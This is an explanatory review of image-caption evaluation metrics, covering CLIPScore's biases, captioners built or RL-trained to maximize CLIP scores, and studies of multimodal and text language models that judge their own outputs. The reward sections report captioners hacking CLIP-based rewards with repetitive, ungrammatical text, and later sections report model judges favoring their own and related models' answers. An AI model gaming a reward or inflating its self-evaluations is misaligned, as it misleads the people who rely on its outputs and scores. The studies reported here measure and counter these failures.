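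A higher CLIPScore may also reflect better captions, and ClipCap's results add to the evidence that CLIP's features can improve them. On nocaps, whose images include many objects that COCO lacks, ClipCap got a CIDEr of 65.8, while Oscar, an earlier and heavier captioner that relies on an object detector, got 63.8. The gap was larger on images containing only objects absent from COCO (49.1 to 45.3). Oscar did better on COCO, with 124.1 to ClipCap's 113.1. Better features don't always raise CLIPScore, though. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) reports that giving a captioner trained on CIDEr a larger CLIP encoder raised its CIDEr from 129.0 to 143.3 but lowered its CLIPScore from 0.757 to 0.750.

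### Human rankings of newer captioners

*CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) collected human judgments that could show whether CLIPScore ranks captioners with a CLIP encoder higher than people do, although it did not study encoders.

The researchers had 14 multimodal models write detailed descriptions of photos of everyday scenes, and they added descriptions written by people. Graduate students who specialized in language processing compared two descriptions of the same photo and chose the better one or declared a tie. They spent an average of 142 seconds on each of 6,522 comparisons. When two students judged the same pair, they agreed 78% of the time. The researchers then ranked the models using the students' choices, and ranked them again using each metric's choices on the same pairs.

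| Evaluator | Agreement on single pairs | Correlation with the human ranking of models |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | −0.57 |
| LongCLIPScore | 40.0% | −0.23 |
| CIDEr | 38.4% | −0.28 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 0.79 |
| Always choosing the longer text | 58.5% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 62.8% | 0.93 |

CLIPScore's ranking of the models correlated negatively with the human ranking. Its agreement with people on single pairs was also poor. Random choices among the three possible verdicts, with as many ties as people declared, would match the human verdicts at least a third of the time. CLIPScore matched them on only 26.6% of pairs from models far apart in the human ranking, such as GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5. It did worst on these pairs, although they should be the easiest to judge.

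At first, this looks like the favoritism that Li and colleagues predicted. LLaVA-1.5 has a CLIP encoder and human judges ranked it last, so a metric that overrated it would get the easy pairs wrong. The judges ranked InternVL2-26B unusually high for an open model, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to its image encoder, which is very large and different from LLaVA-1.5's.

But LLaVA-1.5 also wrote the shortest descriptions, about 74 words on average, while most of the other models wrote more than 100. People generally preferred the models that wrote more. Always choosing the longer text has a correlation of 0.71 with the human ranking, so always choosing the shorter one would have about −0.71. CLIPScore's −0.57 could therefore arise because it scores shorter descriptions higher, even if the shared encoder had no effect.

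CLIP's limit of 77 tokens makes such a leaning plausible, because it cuts off much less of a typical LLaVA-1.5 description than of the longer ones. LongCLIPScore, which uses a version of CLIP adapted to longer text, has a less negative correlation, but it is still −0.23, so the limit is probably not the whole explanation. CLIPScore also does not always give higher scores to shorter text. In Sarto and colleagues' tests on COCO, the long descriptions by Llama 3.2 got the highest CLIPScore.

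The models with OpenAI's original CLIP encoder also tend to be older and weaker, so a metric that overrates weak models for any reason will appear to favor that encoder. CIDEr, which doesn't use CLIP, also ranked the models in roughly reverse order.

Cheng and colleagues measured how much metrics overrate or underrate particular models by subtracting each model's win rate in human judgments from its win rate under the metric. This is close to the preference bias in the equation for the score. They found biases in every metric they examined, averaging 8.2 percentage points for METEOR and 4.4 for GPT-4o. However, they did not group the models by image encoder, so it is unknown whether CLIPScore's errors vary with the captioning model's encoder.

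LLaVA-1.6 would be the most informative model to test because it also has a CLIP encoder but writes longer descriptions than Qwen2-VL-7B, about 125 words compared with 98. GPT-4o rated Qwen2-VL-7B higher when judging both against the same three baseline models. If CLIPScore ranked LLaVA-1.6 higher instead, a bias toward short text could not be the reason.

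## Captioning models built or trained to raise CLIP's score

Some captioning systems, unlike ClipCap and LLaVA, are built or trained specifically to get a high score from CLIP. They either use CLIP to choose the words of each caption or use CLIPScore as a reward in training. Captions from many of these systems get higher CLIPScores than human captions, even when the text is repetitive or ungrammatical.

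### Choosing words with CLIP

CLIP can't write, but it can steer a language model. Tewel, Shalev and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroCap*, combined it with GPT-2 without training either model. ZeroCap writes a caption one token at a time:

1. GPT-2 starts from a prompt such as "Image of a" and gives every possible next token a probability.
2. ZeroCap takes the 512 most probable tokens, adds each one to the sentence so far, and uses CLIP to compare the 512 resulting texts with the image.
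3. It converts the cosines into probabilities. If $s_k$ is the cosine for token k, then

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(s_k/0.01)}{\exp(s_1/0.01) + \dots + \exp(s_{512}/0.01)}$$

4. It adjusts GPT-2's stored record of the preceding words in five small steps, so that GPT-2's probabilities move toward CLIP's. A penalty keeps them from drifting too far from GPT-2's original probabilities, which helps to preserve fluent English.
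5. It picks the next token and repeats the process.

Dividing by 0.01 is the same as multiplying by 100, the largest scale factor allowed in CLIP's training, so small differences in cosine similarity become large differences in probability.

ZeroCap builds captions token by token. GPT-2 splits "zebra" into "zeb" and "ra", and ZeroCap did not pick "zeb", so it described zebras as striped animals. Keeping several candidate sentences at once helped with this.

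*ConZIC* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses CLIP to revise the whole sentence. It starts with 12 blanks and goes over the sentence 15 times. At each position, BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, suggests 200 words. CLIP scores the sentence with each of them, and ConZIC keeps the word with the highest weighted sum of the two models' probabilities, with CLIP weighted 100 times as heavily as BERT. ConZIC then outputs whichever of the 15 versions CLIP scores highest. Each caption takes about 36,000 comparisons between a text and the image.

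The table gives Zeng and colleagues' figures for COCO. CLIP-VL is the CLIP-based captioner from *How Much Can CLIP Benefit Vision-and-Language Tasks?*. MAGIC uses CLIP to influence which words a language model tuned on COCO captions outputs.

| Captioner | Role of CLIP | CLIPScore | RefCLIPScore | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViTCAP | None | 0.73 | 0.80 | 138.1 | 24.1 |
| GRIT | None | 0.77 | 0.82 | 144.2 | 24.3 |
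| VinVL | None | 0.78 | 0.83 | 140.9 | 25.2 |
| ClipCap | Image encoder | 0.77 | 0.81 | 108.4 | 20.1 |
| CLIP-VL | Image encoder | 0.77 | 0.82 | 134.2 | 23.8 |
| MAGIC | Shifts word choices | 0.74 | 0.77 | 48.3 | 10.9 |
| ZeroCap | Steers every token | 0.87 | 0.79 | 14.6 | 5.5 |
| ConZIC | Steers every word, picks the final version | 1.01 | 0.83 | 12.8 | 5.2 |

ConZIC's average score of 1.01 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.40, the top of the range that Hessel and colleagues generally saw for single captions. If these scores are taken at face value, ConZIC's lead over the human captions in the survey by Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara is more than three times the human captions' lead over Show and Tell, a 2015 captioner.

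Zeng and colleagues' ConZIC uses ViT-B/32, the same CLIP model as standard CLIPScore, so its CLIPScore mostly measures how well the method searches for captions that score high. They nevertheless call CLIPScore "the most critical metric for zero-shot IC", meaning image captioning without training on human captions. Tewel and colleagues are more careful, mentioning in passing that their method "is optimized for this".

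An experiment with ConZIC shows that captions need little to score near 1. Zeng and colleagues made ConZIC use the same pattern of word types for every image, including two verbs in a row followed by an adverb. They note that the pattern doesn't suit every image, but the captions still averaged 0.96.

CIDEr exaggerates how bad ZeroCap's and ConZIC's captions are, because it rewards COCO's style and neither system learned from COCO captions. For one photo of a birthday cake, VinVL wrote "A blue cake with candy on top of it", and ZeroCap wrote "Sean's truck cake". But style can't explain the whole gap, because on SPICE, which compares content instead of phrasing, the two systems score about a quarter as high as most of the supervised captioners.

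Adding references to CLIPScore didn't expose the problem. ConZIC's RefCLIPScore equals VinVL's because its very high CLIPScore makes up for captions that resemble the references much less. RefCLIPScore is the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and a caption's similarity to its nearest reference, so that similarity can be estimated from the average scores. It is roughly 0.70 for ConZIC and 0.89 for VinVL.

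Using CLIP to write captions doesn't always produce a high CLIPScore, as MAGIC shows. How much the score is inflated seems to depend on how strongly the system selects for text that CLIP scores highly.

### Steering without CLIP and scoring with another model

Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced CLIP in a system like ZeroCap. Their method, TextUnlock, starts from an ordinary image classifier that sorts pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They train a small network to map the classifier's image features into a text encoder's embedding space, so that an image's similarities to the 1,000 category names reproduce the classifier's probabilities. The similarity between an image and any text can then steer a language model, as CLIP's similarity score does in ZeroCap.

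With a ResNet50 classifier, this captioner scored 15.9 on CIDEr and 6.2 on SPICE, slightly above both ZeroCap and ConZIC. The best version scored 18.7 and 7.2. Most versions did worse than ZeroCap on BLEU, and a lead of a few points may not mean much when all the scores are this low. Still, if ZeroCap's and ConZIC's high CLIPScores reflected much better descriptions, their captions should have scored higher on CIDEr and SPICE, which compare captions with human ones, than captions steered by a classifier limited to 1,000 categories.

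Another way to check the scores is to use a different evaluator. *Zero-Shot Video Captioning with Evolving Pseudo-Tokens* (Tewel, Shalev and colleagues, 2022), from the ZeroCap team, scores video captions with both CLIP and BLIP, another model that measures how well images and texts match. The paper's method uses CLIP to improve a whole sentence over 16 attempts, whereas VNS-GRU is a captioner trained on human descriptions of videos.

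| Captioner | CLIP score | BLIP score | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNS-GRU | 0.626 | 0.623 | 53.0 |
| ZeroCap, adapted to video | 0.710 | 0.575 | 5.8 |
| The new CLIP-steered method | 0.775 | 0.675 | 11.3 |

Much of ZeroCap's advantage over VNS-GRU depends on being scored with CLIP, the model that guides its captions. On one set of videos, ZeroCap scored clearly higher than VNS-GRU under CLIP but lower under BLIP. On a second set, ZeroCap again led by a wide margin under CLIP, but the two scored almost the same under BLIP.

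The new method scored highest under both evaluators. Its captions may fit the videos better, since steering with CLIP pushes captions toward relevant words as well as toward CLIP's mistakes. But BLIP may share some of those mistakes, and without human ratings the two explanations are hard to separate.

### CLIPScore as a training reward

A captioner trained by reinforcement learning usually starts by learning to imitate human captions. After that, each caption c that it writes gets a reward R(c) from the metric, and its weights change in proportion to

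$$(R(c) - b)\,\nabla \log P(c)$$

P(c) is the probability that the captioner gives to the caption, and ∇ log P(c) is the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest. The baseline b is typically the reward for other captions of the same image. The update makes a caption more probable if its reward R is above b and less probable if R is below b. Grammar and accuracy affect the update only if they affect R.

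Li and colleagues trained a captioner using L-CLIPScore, their compressed version of CLIPScore, as the reward. Training on L-CLIPScore instead of CIDEr raised the captioner's L-CLIPScore from 76.3 to 82.3 (where 100 corresponds to a CLIPScore of 1) but cut its CIDEr from 114.5 to 47.2. The captions became ungrammatical and repeated words for visible things. Li and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the intended task better.

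The captioner's image features did not come from CLIP, so a system can exploit a CLIP-based metric without using a CLIP encoder. SPICE fell only from 19.9 to 18.2, which suggests that the captions still named many of the right objects and mostly lost their sentence structure.

Li and colleagues avoided the collapse by weighting CIDEr and the version of L-CLIPScore with references equally in the reward. The captioner scored 118.7 on CIDEr and 77.7 on L-CLIPScore, both higher than with CIDEr alone. In further runs, L-CLIPScore made up 30%, 50% or 70% of the reward, and CIDEr stayed between 115 and 117. (The paper's formula reverses these weights, but its results for the two pure rewards fit only this reading.) CIDEr varies much more between captions than L-CLIPScore does, which may be why giving it 30% of the reward was enough to keep the sentences intact.

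### A grammar reward and a human test

Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, tried to fix the grammar without using references in the reward. They made bad captions by randomly repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words in human ones. They then fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder together with a small added network that estimates the probability g that a caption is grammatical. The new reward was

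$$R = 2 \times \text{CLIPScore} + g$$

The last column of the table shows how often CLIP, given only the caption, ranked the right image first among the COCO test images.

| Reward | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Right image ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIPScore and CIDEr | 0.772 | 124.6 | 24.4% |
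| CLIPScore and grammar | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% |

The captioner trained on CLIPScore alone ended its caption for an airport photo with "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". Its captions for a picture of elephants and for one of a man cycling past a train both ended in "motion stance ear stance", although neither the train nor the cyclist explains the word "ear". Such phrases probably raise CLIPScore for many different images, so the captioner learns to add them whether or not they describe the picture.

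CLIP found the right image 29.5% of the time from human captions and 42.5% of the time from these broken ones. The broken captions may contain more distinguishing details, but because CLIP also did the searching, this test can't show whether a person would find them more useful.

Cho and colleagues also had people list the objects, backgrounds and relations in 1,000 images. Captions contained 13.1% of the listed background words when the model was trained on CIDEr, 20.8% when it was trained on CLIPScore, and 21.8% when the grammar reward was added to CLIPScore. This suggests a real gain in detail, although the measure favors longer captions because it doesn't penalize extra words.

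Their human test covered only the captioner with the grammar reward. For each of 50 images, ten people compared its caption with a rival's. Overall, they preferred its captions 51.0% of the time and the CIDEr-trained captioner's 30.8% of the time, and the rest were ties. When the rival was the captioner trained only by imitation, they preferred the grammar-reward captions 49.0% of the time and the rival's 41.8% of the time.

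Cho and colleagues describe both results as a strong preference, but only the first is convincing. The second, a seven-point lead over the imitation-trained captioner, would have a margin of error of about eight points even if all 500 choices had been independent.

The win over the CIDEr-trained captioner shows that training a captioner on CLIPScore can raise its score and also produce captions that people prefer. The grammar reward limited CLIPScore to 0.793. The human raters did not rate captions from the run that reached 0.860, so the evidence against those captions comes from word-overlap metrics and from reading them.

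The damage also depends on how far training raises CLIPScore. When Qiu and colleagues trained FIBER on CLIPScore, its score rose much less and its CIDEr did not fall, though its gender errors increased slightly.

### Each captioner does best on its own reward

In *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* (2024), Sarto, Moratelli and colleagues trained the same captioner on five different rewards. One was PAC-S++, their improved version of PAC-S, for which they fine-tuned CLIP on COCO's captions and on machine-made captions and images. RefPAC-S++ adds references the way RefCLIPScore does. The highest score in each column is in bold.

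| Reward | CIDEr | CLIPScore | PAC-S++ | RefCLIPScore | RefPAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 112.4 | 0.755 | 0.712 | 0.804 | 0.794 |
| CIDEr | **129.6** | 0.751 | 0.714 | 0.806 | 0.799 |
| CLIPScore | 1.1 | **0.844** | 0.744 | 0.767 | 0.776 |
| PAC-S++ | 36.3 | 0.813 | **0.755** | 0.801 | 0.795 |
| RefCLIPScore | 92.5 | 0.799 | 0.735 | **0.829** | 0.807 |
| RefPAC-S++ | 109.1 | 0.784 | 0.740 | 0.822 | **0.811** |

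Under every metric, the captioner trained on that metric ranked first. This was also true when the captioner used CLIP's larger ViT-L/14 encoder. Anyone comparing these captioners with a metric used to train one of them would decide the winner by choosing the metric.

The grammar measurements are clearer evidence that CLIPScore training did harm than the CIDEr of 1.1, because CIDEr is near zero for any long description, however good. Captions repeated about 12 words on average, up from 1.5 before this training, and 99.2% ended in an unsuitable word, such as a preposition or an article (34.8% with the larger encoder). CLIPScore still ranked this captioner first, so it no longer measured which captions were better.

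PAC-S++ also rated the damaged captions above those from the captioner with no reward (0.744 versus 0.712). A researcher who trained on CLIPScore and checked the result with PAC-S++ would have concluded that the captions had improved. As with reranking in translation, a closely related metric failed as a check. The Polos score did fall, from 0.651 to 0.635. Polos also contains a CLIP model, but it uses references, and Wada and colleagues trained it on human ratings.

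CIDEr also has weaknesses as a training target. After a model was trained to raise its CIDEr score, 24.7% of its captions ended in an unsuitable word, up from 0.3%. One caption was "Three people sitting on a bench on a." The model's CIDEr score rose by 17 points, but its Polos score stayed at 0.651.

Training on PAC-S++ was less harmful than training on CLIPScore. Only 0.7% of captions had a bad ending, and the Polos score rose to 0.658, but each caption still repeated about five words. The reference-based rewards produced fewer repetitions and the highest Polos scores, 0.679 and 0.677. Polos also uses references, so it may favor captions trained with those rewards.

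Moratelli and colleagues tried to fix the reward by fine-tuning CLIP to give low scores to flawed captions. These captions came from models trained with the reference-based versions of CLIPScore and PAC-S as rewards. They then used the fine-tuned model, Self-Cap, as the reward for a new captioner. With ViT-B/32 as its encoder, the captioner reached a CIDEr of 81.4, compared with 40.7 when trained with PAC-S and 1.1 with CLIPScore. It repeated 2.6 words per caption, compared with 5.1 for PAC-S and 11.2 for CLIPScore.

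The failed captions had to come from real captioners. When Moratelli and colleagues instead made bad captions manually, by cutting sentences short, repeating words or swapping them, CIDEr reached only 41.2. Training a captioner on a metric seems to expose weaknesses in the metric that researchers don't think to imitate. Self-Cap may have other weaknesses, and the results include no human ratings to show how much better its captions are.

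### The same effect in image generation

Image generators can also raise CLIP's score without satisfying people. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of steering a model that turns noise into an image step by step. CLIP guidance shifts each step in the direction that raises CLIP's similarity between the image and the prompt. Classifier-free guidance, which doesn't use CLIP, has the generator make one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. CLIP guidance did better on CLIP's score, but people preferred classifier-free guidance both for realism (Elo ratings of 82.7 to −73.2) and for how well the image matched the prompt (110.9 to 29.3). On the usual Elo scale, classifier-free guidance would win about 71% of comparisons on realism and 62% on matching the prompt. The second result matters more here because CLIP's score is supposed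 to measure how well an image matches its prompt. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial examples, images that raise the score of the CLIP model used for evaluation without matching the prompt better.

### Captioners that were not tuned to CLIP's score

Training a captioner to imitate human captions doesn't reward text like "motion stance ear stance", even if the captioner uses CLIP's image encoder. So the failures of captioners trained on CLIPScore don't show that the metric favors ClipCap or LLaVA. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, the two captioners that used CLIP's encoder but weren't built or trained to raise CLIP's score both scored 0.77, while the three without CLIP scored 0.73, 0.77 and 0.78.

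Those figures don't rule out a small bias either. ClipCap has the same CLIPScore as GRIT, although its CIDEr is 36 points lower. CLIPScore could be overrating ClipCap, but the difference could also arise because ClipCap wasn't trained on CIDEr. Such training can raise CIDEr considerably without raising CLIPScore, as it did for Sarto and colleagues.

Moratelli and colleagues did not set out to test for bias, but their results allow a closer comparison. They trained the same captioner with three of CLIP's image encoders, including ViT-B/32, which standard CLIPScore also uses.

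| Image encoder | CIDEr, imitation only | CLIPScore, imitation only | CIDEr, after training on CIDEr | CLIPScore, after training on CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 109.8 | 0.743 | 126.8 | 0.739 |
| ViT-B/32 | 112.4 | 0.755 | 129.0 | 0.757 |
| ViT-L/14 | 126.6 | 0.758 | 143.3 | 0.750 |

Replacing ResNet50 with ViT-B/32 raised CIDEr by only two or three points but raised CLIPScore by 0.012 to 0.018. Moving from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 raised CIDEr substantially but raised CLIPScore little or not at all. One would expect this pattern if sharing CLIPScore's exact encoder added around 0.01 to a captioner's score.

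This is weak evidence, because CIDEr is an imperfect measure of quality and each combination has only one captioner. All three encoders also come from CLIP, so the comparison can't show whether CLIPScore is biased toward CLIP-based captioners over others. If the bonus is real, it is several times smaller than the 0.089 that Sarto and colleagues' captioner gained from training on CLIPScore, but it could still change rankings.

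## Multimodal language models that judge their own captions

Some newer reference-free metrics use a multimodal language model, rather than CLIP, to grade a caption against its image. Their scores tend to match human judgments better than CLIPScore does, but these models can also write captions, so a model can end up grading its own. The evidence suggests that models overrate their own captions, though it doesn't show by how much.

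### How FLEUR and G-VEval grade a caption

Lee, Park and Kang (2024), in *FLEUR*, used LLaVA-1.5 as the judge. Their prompt asks for a number from 0.0 (the caption does not describe the image at all) to 1.0 (it describes the image accurately and clearly). LLaVA keeps giving the same few numbers, which leaves many captions tied. FLEUR therefore uses the probability that LLaVA assigns to each digit, not just the digits it writes. If $p_k$ is the probability of digit k in the first decimal place and $q_k$ its probability in the second, then

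$$\text{FLEUR} = 0.1\sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,p_k + 0.01\sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,q_k$$

FLEUR smooths LLaVA's score by weighting each possible digit by its probability. If LLaVA outputs 0.85 but gives 8 and 7 almost equal probability as the first digit, and nearly all the probability to 5 as the second, the FLEUR score is about 0.80. This smoothing raised the metric's Kendall's tau on Flickr8K-Expert from 34.9 to 53.0, slightly above CLIPScore's 51.2. FLEUR's lead over CLIPScore was larger on Composite, at 63.5 to 53.8.

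*G-VEval* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o instead. GPT-4o writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 100, and the metric averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Without reference captions, G-VEval reached a tau of 61.5 on Flickr8K-Expert, ten points above CLIPScore. Adding references lowered its tau to 60.5.

FLEUR, like CLIPScore, still depends on CLIP, because the model it uses, LLaVA-1.5, encodes images with CLIP's ViT-L/14. FLEUR could therefore miss the same visual details as a captioner that uses that encoder. OpenAI has not disclosed which image encoder GPT-4o uses.

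Lee and colleagues also checked whether FLEUR is biased toward LLaVA's own writing. Short descriptions by LLaVA scored 0.1 higher on average than human captions from Pascal-50S. That is a large gap on a scale from 0 to 1, but they could not tell whether bias caused it. LLaVA often gave a bird's color and species where the human wrote only "bird", and in other cases the human caption had more detail.

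### Twelve models grade one another

In April 2026, Koyama and colleagues published a study designed to separate preference from quality. Twelve multimodal models each wrote a one-sentence caption for the same 4,500 images from nocaps. Every model then used G-VEval's prompts to grade all 54,000 captions, including its own, once with human references and once without. This produced 1,296,000 scores.

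Koyama and colleagues had reason to expect self-preference because earlier studies found that language models used as judges overrate text to which they assign a high probability. A model generates captions from words it rates as probable, so it will usually assign a very high probability to its own caption when grading it.

Their method, Philautia-Eval, has four steps:

1. Average each evaluator's scores for each captioner over all the images. This gives a table with a row for each captioner and a column for each evaluator.
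2. Standardize each column, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes differences in strictness. With references, for example, DeepSeek-VL2 gave an average score of 0.819 and Molmo gave 0.490.
3. Standardize each row in the same way. This removes differences in quality, using the average of all the evaluators as the measure of a captioner's quality.
4. Read the diagonal, where each model grades itself. A positive value, which they call the philautia score, means that a model rates its own captions higher than the panel does on average.

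Here is an invented example with three models, after the first step:

| Captioner | Scored by A | Scored by B | Scored by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

B is the most lenient evaluator and gives even the worst captions 0.80. After the second step, the scores for C's captions are −1.22 from A, −1.41 from B and 0 from C itself. Their mean is −0.88 and their standard deviation is 0.63, so C's philautia score is (0 + 0.88) / 0.63 = 1.40. Doing the same for every row gives:

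| Captioner | Scored by A | Scored by B | Scored by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.71** | −1.41 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.22 | **1.10** | −1.32 |
| C | −0.55 | −0.85 | **1.40** |

C has the clearest self-preference, since A and B both rank its captions last, while C ranks them second. A's positive score is much weaker evidence, because C rates A's captions as highly as A does, and A's rating is above the average only because B rates them lower. A single positive score is therefore weak evidence of self-preference, and the pattern across many models matters more.

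### All twelve models favored their own captions

In the real study, all 12 philautia scores were positive, with and without references. If the scores were independent and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, all 12 would be positive about once in 4,000 tries. The table shows the scores without references. Its last column is for Pomms, a combined judge discussed below.

| Model | Image encoder | Language model | Its score for its own captions | Pomms's score for its captions |
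|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | InternViT | InternLM 2.5 | 3.03 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | SigLIP | DeepSeekMoE | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 1.84 | 0.18 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | SigLIP | Qwen2 | 1.83 | −0.90 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | CLIP | Vicuna | 1.26 | −0.18 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | CLIP | Phi-3 | 1.26 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Its own | Qwen2.5 | 1.12 | 0.67 |
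| Gemma-3-4B | SigLIP | Gemma 3 | 1.10 | −0.33 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | CLIP | Vicuna | 1.09 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| Eagle2-9B | SigLIP and ConvNeXt | Qwen2.5 | 1.05 | 0.01 |
| Molmo-7B | CLIP | Qwen2 | 0.86 | −0.26 |

Including human references in the prompt did not reliably lower the philautia score. The score was lower with references for GPT-4o (0.55) and DeepSeek-VL2 (1.33), but higher for Gemini (2.64), LLaVA-1.5 (2.36) and Molmo (2.62). It hardly changed for InternVL2.5.

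In some cases, models seem to have the same blind spots when judging captions as when writing them. Gemini mistook wood in a photo for beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most evaluators gave this caption less than their usual score, but Gemini gave it a perfect 1.000. DeepSeek-VL2 mistook a bow for a blowgun and gave its caption 0.940, also well above its average.

Gemini may have scored its caption near 1.000 because it favors its own phrasing, or because it misread the photo the same way twice. Having Gemini score another model's caption that mentions the same nonexistent beekeeper would help distinguish the two. If that caption also scored near 1.000, the problem would be Gemini's perception of the image rather than a preference for its own writing. Koyama and colleagues do not report such a test.

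### Related models

The models also tended to favor captions from some related models. Four of the 12 models (Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision) are built on Qwen language models. Nine of the 12 scores these four gave one another's captions were positive. Only one of the 495 possible groups of four models had a higher count. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because 12 coin flips would produce nine or more heads about 7% of the time.

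LLaVA-1.5 favored two later models in its own family. Without references, it gave LLaVA-NeXT's captions 1.40 and LLaVA-OneVision's 1.30, while LLaVA-NeXT gave its own captions only 1.09. LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and its connector, which passes image features to the language model. LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on image descriptions that a larger LLaVA-NeXT model generated.

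GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favored each other, but OpenAI has not disclosed enough about GPT-4o for outsiders to tell why.

### What Philautia-Eval can miss

Philautia-Eval has no outside measure of quality, so if all 12 evaluators overrate a captioner by the same amount, the third step removes the excess as if it were quality. This is a problem because the models may all favor machine-written text. The study used human captions only as references, so it could not have detected the kind of preference that Lee and colleagues suspected in FLEUR.

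One unusual evaluator can also distort a whole row, because an outlier raises the row's standard deviation and so shrinks the other values. With references, Qwen2.5-VL had the lowest philautia score, at 0.49, but LLaVA-1.5 had given Qwen2.5-VL's captions −3.25, the lowest value in the table. When Koyama and colleagues left LLaVA-1.5 out, Qwen2.5-VL's philautia score nearly doubled to 0.93.

The scores also don't measure how large a bias is. In a row of 12 standardized values, none can exceed √11, or about 3.32. If 11 evaluators give a captioner exactly the same score and the twelfth, the captioner itself, gives a slightly higher one, the captioner's philautia score will be 3.32 however small the difference is. InternVL2.5's 3.03 is close to this limit, so its rating of its own captions clearly stood out from the other evaluators' ratings, but the gap could still be too small to change a ranking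 of captioners.

### Combining several judges

Koyama and colleagues' remedy, Pomms, is a weighted combination of several evaluators. An algorithm picked the models one at a time, and the researchers fitted the weights to human ratings in Nebula's training set. The version they examined most closely combines GPT-4o, InternVL2.5, Eagle2, LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL2.

For all 12 captioners, the value Pomms gave was closer to zero than the captioner's own philautia score by at least 0.4, although for LLaVA-OneVision it changed sign, from 1.83 to −0.90. Much of this improvement was guaranteed because Philautia-Eval measures how far an evaluator is from the panel's average, and Pomms is an average of five of the panel's 12 members. If all 12 shared a bias, Pomms would have it too and still get values near zero.

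Agreement with people is a more independent check, and Pomms did about as well on it as GPT-4o alone. Its tau was 56.4 on Nebula, compared with 56.1 for GPT-4o, and 59.0 on Flickr8K-Expert, compared with 61.5. A version with only three models (GPT-4o, InternVL2.5 and Eagle2) did better on both datasets, with 56.6 and 62.7. But the captions in these datasets come from people and older captioning models, so the results can't show whether Pomms is fairer to the 12 models in the study. Pomms also takes a lot of computation, because it runs several large models on every caption.

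### Holding quality fixed with outside judgments

Studies of text-only judges have used better measures of quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* used math, coding and factual questions, which have objectively correct answers. Eleven judges each compared their own answers with those of the same seven models. On math problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

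The 86% may not all be self-preference, because a model that fails to solve a problem may also be bad at grading other solutions to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* controlled for this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer, and counted only the extra support for the judge's own answer as self-preference. On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54% of being the better one, 20 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers 33%, no more than it gave other models'. Across 37,448 comparisons in several kinds of task, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this control.

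When a task has no correct answer, researchers need an outside judgment to test a model for self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the majority vote of three outside models. It measured how often a judge preferred its own answer, then subtracted how often the outside models preferred it. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama chose Qwen's 50.0% of the time. The outside models chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen if anything underrated its own answers.

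The outside models were a reasonable but imperfect substitute for human judges. On 100 instructions, they chose the larger of two Llama models 66% of the time, and human annotators chose it 63% of the time. The models and annotators picked the same winner in 74 cases.

Small models scored highest on this measure of self-preference, but their scores may only reflect poor judging. Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the outside models did. A judge that picks at random would produce a similar gap, because it chooses its own answer half the time. If the outside models choose that answer only 8% of the time, the gap is 42 points. The reanalysis supports this explanation. Qwen2.5-0.5B gave its own worse answers a 49.8% chance of being better, almost the same as it gave other models' worse answers.

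Chen and colleagues also had another model rewrite both answers in the same style. This reduced the measured self-preference of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 points to 7.2, which suggests that wording accounts for part of it. When they trained a Llama and a Qwen model on the same conversations, the two models showed self-preference of only 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions tuned by their developers. However, two models with the same training may come to favor each other's answers as much as their own, and a test that only compares the two models' answers would not detect this.

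Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared the grades that trained human raters and nine language models gave to 5,364 answers written by those models. Among answers that humans rated equally, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own higher than other models'. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias toward their own answers, and Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. GPT and Claude models also favored other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral models did not.

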